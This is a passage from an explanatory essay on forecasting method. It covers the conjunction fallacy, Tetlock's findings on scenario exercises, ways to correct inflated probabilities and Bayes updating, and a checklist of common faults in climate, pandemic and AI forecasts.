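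Professional forecasters make this mistake too. At a congress in 1982, some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Others estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although both events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, confirm that people often overestimate the chance of several events happening together.

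Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' forecasts, tested scenario exercises on some of those experts. They gave probabilities for the possible futures of Canada, which Quebec's separatists were threatening to break up, and of the Japanese economy. They then worked through detailed scenarios and gave new probabilities. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), the probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, and the average expert's total for Canada was 158 percent afterwards. The exercise also raised the probabilities of events that didn't happen, which made the forecasts less accurate.

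Tetlock sorted his experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes forecast better in nearly all his tests. But LeCompte, reviewing Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, notes that the scenario exercises misled foxes more than hedgehogs. They also misled specialists more than outsiders, and scenarios that described change had more effect than those that described things staying the same.

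This is a problem for anyone who has followed the method so far. A forecaster who reduces the future to climate is thinking like a hedgehog, and the remedy is to consider many causes, as a fox would. But Tetlock's exercises misled foxes most, and the city's forecaster has become one by listing the drivers and writing vivid descriptions of three societies.

Scenarios do not always distort judgement this way. In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) ran three experiments with working experts and found that using several scenarios neither raised nor lowered their confidence overall. The experts judged an investment more favourably after seeing it do well in a scenario, and less favourably after seeing it do badly. They were judging investments, whereas Tetlock's experts were estimating the chance of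 events, so both findings can be right.

### What helps

Dividing every probability by the total corrects the sum but not the proportions. Someone who gives three outcomes 60, 50 and 48 percent can divide by 1.58 and get 38, 32 and 30, but an outlandish outcome that gained too much during the exercise keeps its inflated share. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock's experts saw their error, hedgehogs went back to the estimates they had made before the exercise, while foxes moved towards the proportions it had given them.

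The forecaster should write down probabilities before writing any stories, starting with the broadest split. For the city, the forecaster first estimates how likely a rival world is (60 percent), then how likely the city is to stay capable in such a world (50 percent). After writing the stories, the forecaster can change a number only by pointing to a fact that was missing earlier, not because a paragraph about refugees is vivid.

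A little training seems to help. In a series of forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies funded from 2011, the Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock co-led, trained volunteers for less than an hour a year. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes two kinds of course, one on probabilistic reasoning and one on scenarios. In the scenario course, forecasters learned to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100 percent and to consider best and worst cases. Trained forecasters were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained ones, and Collins calls this a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. Most of the questions closed within a year, so the result is only weak evidence about forecasts for 2050.

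Forecasters should also allow for being wrong about how the world works. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts almost always calculated the odds as if their own view were correct. The city's forecaster could hold back 10 percent of the probability for societies that nobody has described, including the badly run city in an open world, which failed the consistency test by a single point. The other weights would shrink to 0.36, 0.27 and 0.27, and the chance of passing 50 million would be between 40.5 and 50.5 percent, whatever the missing societies are like.

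The wording of the question also affects the range people give. Many scenario planners ask for "plausible" extremes, believing that the word frees people from thinking about probabilities. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment that tested this on 264 people. Participants saw the median British house price, £264,244, and a diagram of what drives it, then gave high and low values for a year later. The gap between the two was about £76,000 for people asked for "probable" values, £91,000 for "plausible" values and £193,000 for "surprising" values. On a second question, about Covid-19 deaths, "plausible" and "probable" ranges did not differ significantly. The participants were not experts, and a wider range is not always better, but asking for a surprising value is an easy way to find out what a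 team has left out.

Forecasters should then revise the probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose a tariff war breaks out by 2030, and its chance was 60 percent in the rival society and 20 percent in the open one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies each society's weight by the chance of a tariff war in that society, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The weight on the open society drops from 0.40 to 0.18, and the chance of passing 50 million rises from 45 to 61 percent. Few people would revise their forecasts that much. When events proved Tetlock's experts wrong, foxes shifted their views by 59 percent of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. Writing the rule down in advance makes it harder to explain the evidence away.

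### Checking anyone's forecast

Readers can find the most common faults in a forecast from its text, without rerunning the models. The same faults also appear in forecasts about pandemics and AI.

| Fault | In a climate forecast | In a pandemic forecast | In an AI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen population | A count of people with no year attached | Everyone keeps meeting as many people as before the outbreak | The share of today's jobs that machines could do |
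| Unnamed baseline | "Incomes will fall by a fifth", with no "compared with" | "Excess deaths", with no account of how many were expected | "AI will add a tenth to output", with no growth path without AI |
| One social pathway, many models | Twenty climate models, all run with SSP2 | Many infection rates, one set of government rules | Fast, medium and slow progress, with the same laws and trade in each |
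| Missing interaction | Separate totals for warming and population, simply added | Deaths from the virus and from full hospitals, simply added | Jobs lost to AI and to a recession, simply added |
| No chance of surprise | The highest model run presented as the worst case | No new variant and no early vaccine | No ban, no serious accident and no sudden advance |

Readers can often tell whether a forecast holds population constant by dividing the number of people affected by their share of humanity, as with the Oxford figures on extreme heat. If a forecast for 2050 gives a result near today's 8.3 billion, the researchers assumed that the world's population would not change.

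The choice of baseline can change the size of a result more than the evidence does. Hausfather and colleagues put warming by 2100 at about 2.8°C in an illustrative version of the new medium scenario. That is 1.7°C less than in RCP8.5, but only 0.7°C less than the average of the older scenarios without climate policy, about 3.5°C. Readers who see a change reported without a baseline should look for one in the methods section before repeating the number.

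When many climate models share one social pathway, their range covers only uncertainty about the climate. The city's forecaster used all three societies and got a range of 18 to 112 million person-days. Using only the rival but capable society would have given 47 to 63 million. This is usually visible in a paper's list of scenarios, which might include a dozen climate models but only one SSP.

Forecasters can spot a missing interaction by adding up the drivers' separate effects and comparing the sum with the total change. In the rival and poor city, the separate effects of warming and social change came to less than two-thirds of the rise. If the shares add up to exactly 100 percent and no interaction is mentioned, somebody has divided the interaction among the drivers or left it out.

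Missing surprises are the hardest fault to see in a forecast, because the only sign in the text is a range that never goes beyond the models. Careful researchers can remove surprises on purpose. Rennert and colleagues interviewed ten growth experts, one of whom included events that would end global civilisation. The team dropped that expert's answers, explaining that such events were outside the survey's scope and distorted the combined result. That is reasonable for a calculation about regulations, but anyone using the projections for another purpose should know that they exclude such events.

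The city's forecast fails this check as well. The open city of 2050 has 2.4 million people with cooling, more than either of the other societies, so a power failure would cut off cooling for the most people there. Five days without power during a heatwave would add 12 million person-days of exposure, raising the total above today's level even in the best future. If such a failure has a 10 percent chance of happening that year, the chance that exposure rises goes from 60 to 64 percent.

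A famous Covid-19 forecast also treated the population as frozen. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if the government did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour. The researchers called that condition unlikely, but many people quoted the number as a prediction. By the summer of 2022, after lockdowns and vaccines, the United Kingdom had recorded about 200,000 deaths. We can't use that count to test the estimate, because its condition never held. The model also left out harms that worried Hulme, such as postponed cancer operations, so it could overstate deaths from the virus and still understate the total harm.

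Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two, has the same structure as a climate-only study. They applied what computers might become able to do to the mix of jobs that existed in 2010, as they said. American employers added about 20 million jobs in the ten years after the estimate. Frey and Osborne may still have been right about the machines, since a job can be at risk for years before anyone automates it, and AI has since become far more capable. But a minister who wants to know how many people will be out of work in 2040 also needs forecasts of how many workers will have retired, what new jobs will exist, and whether laws or customers will require a human being.
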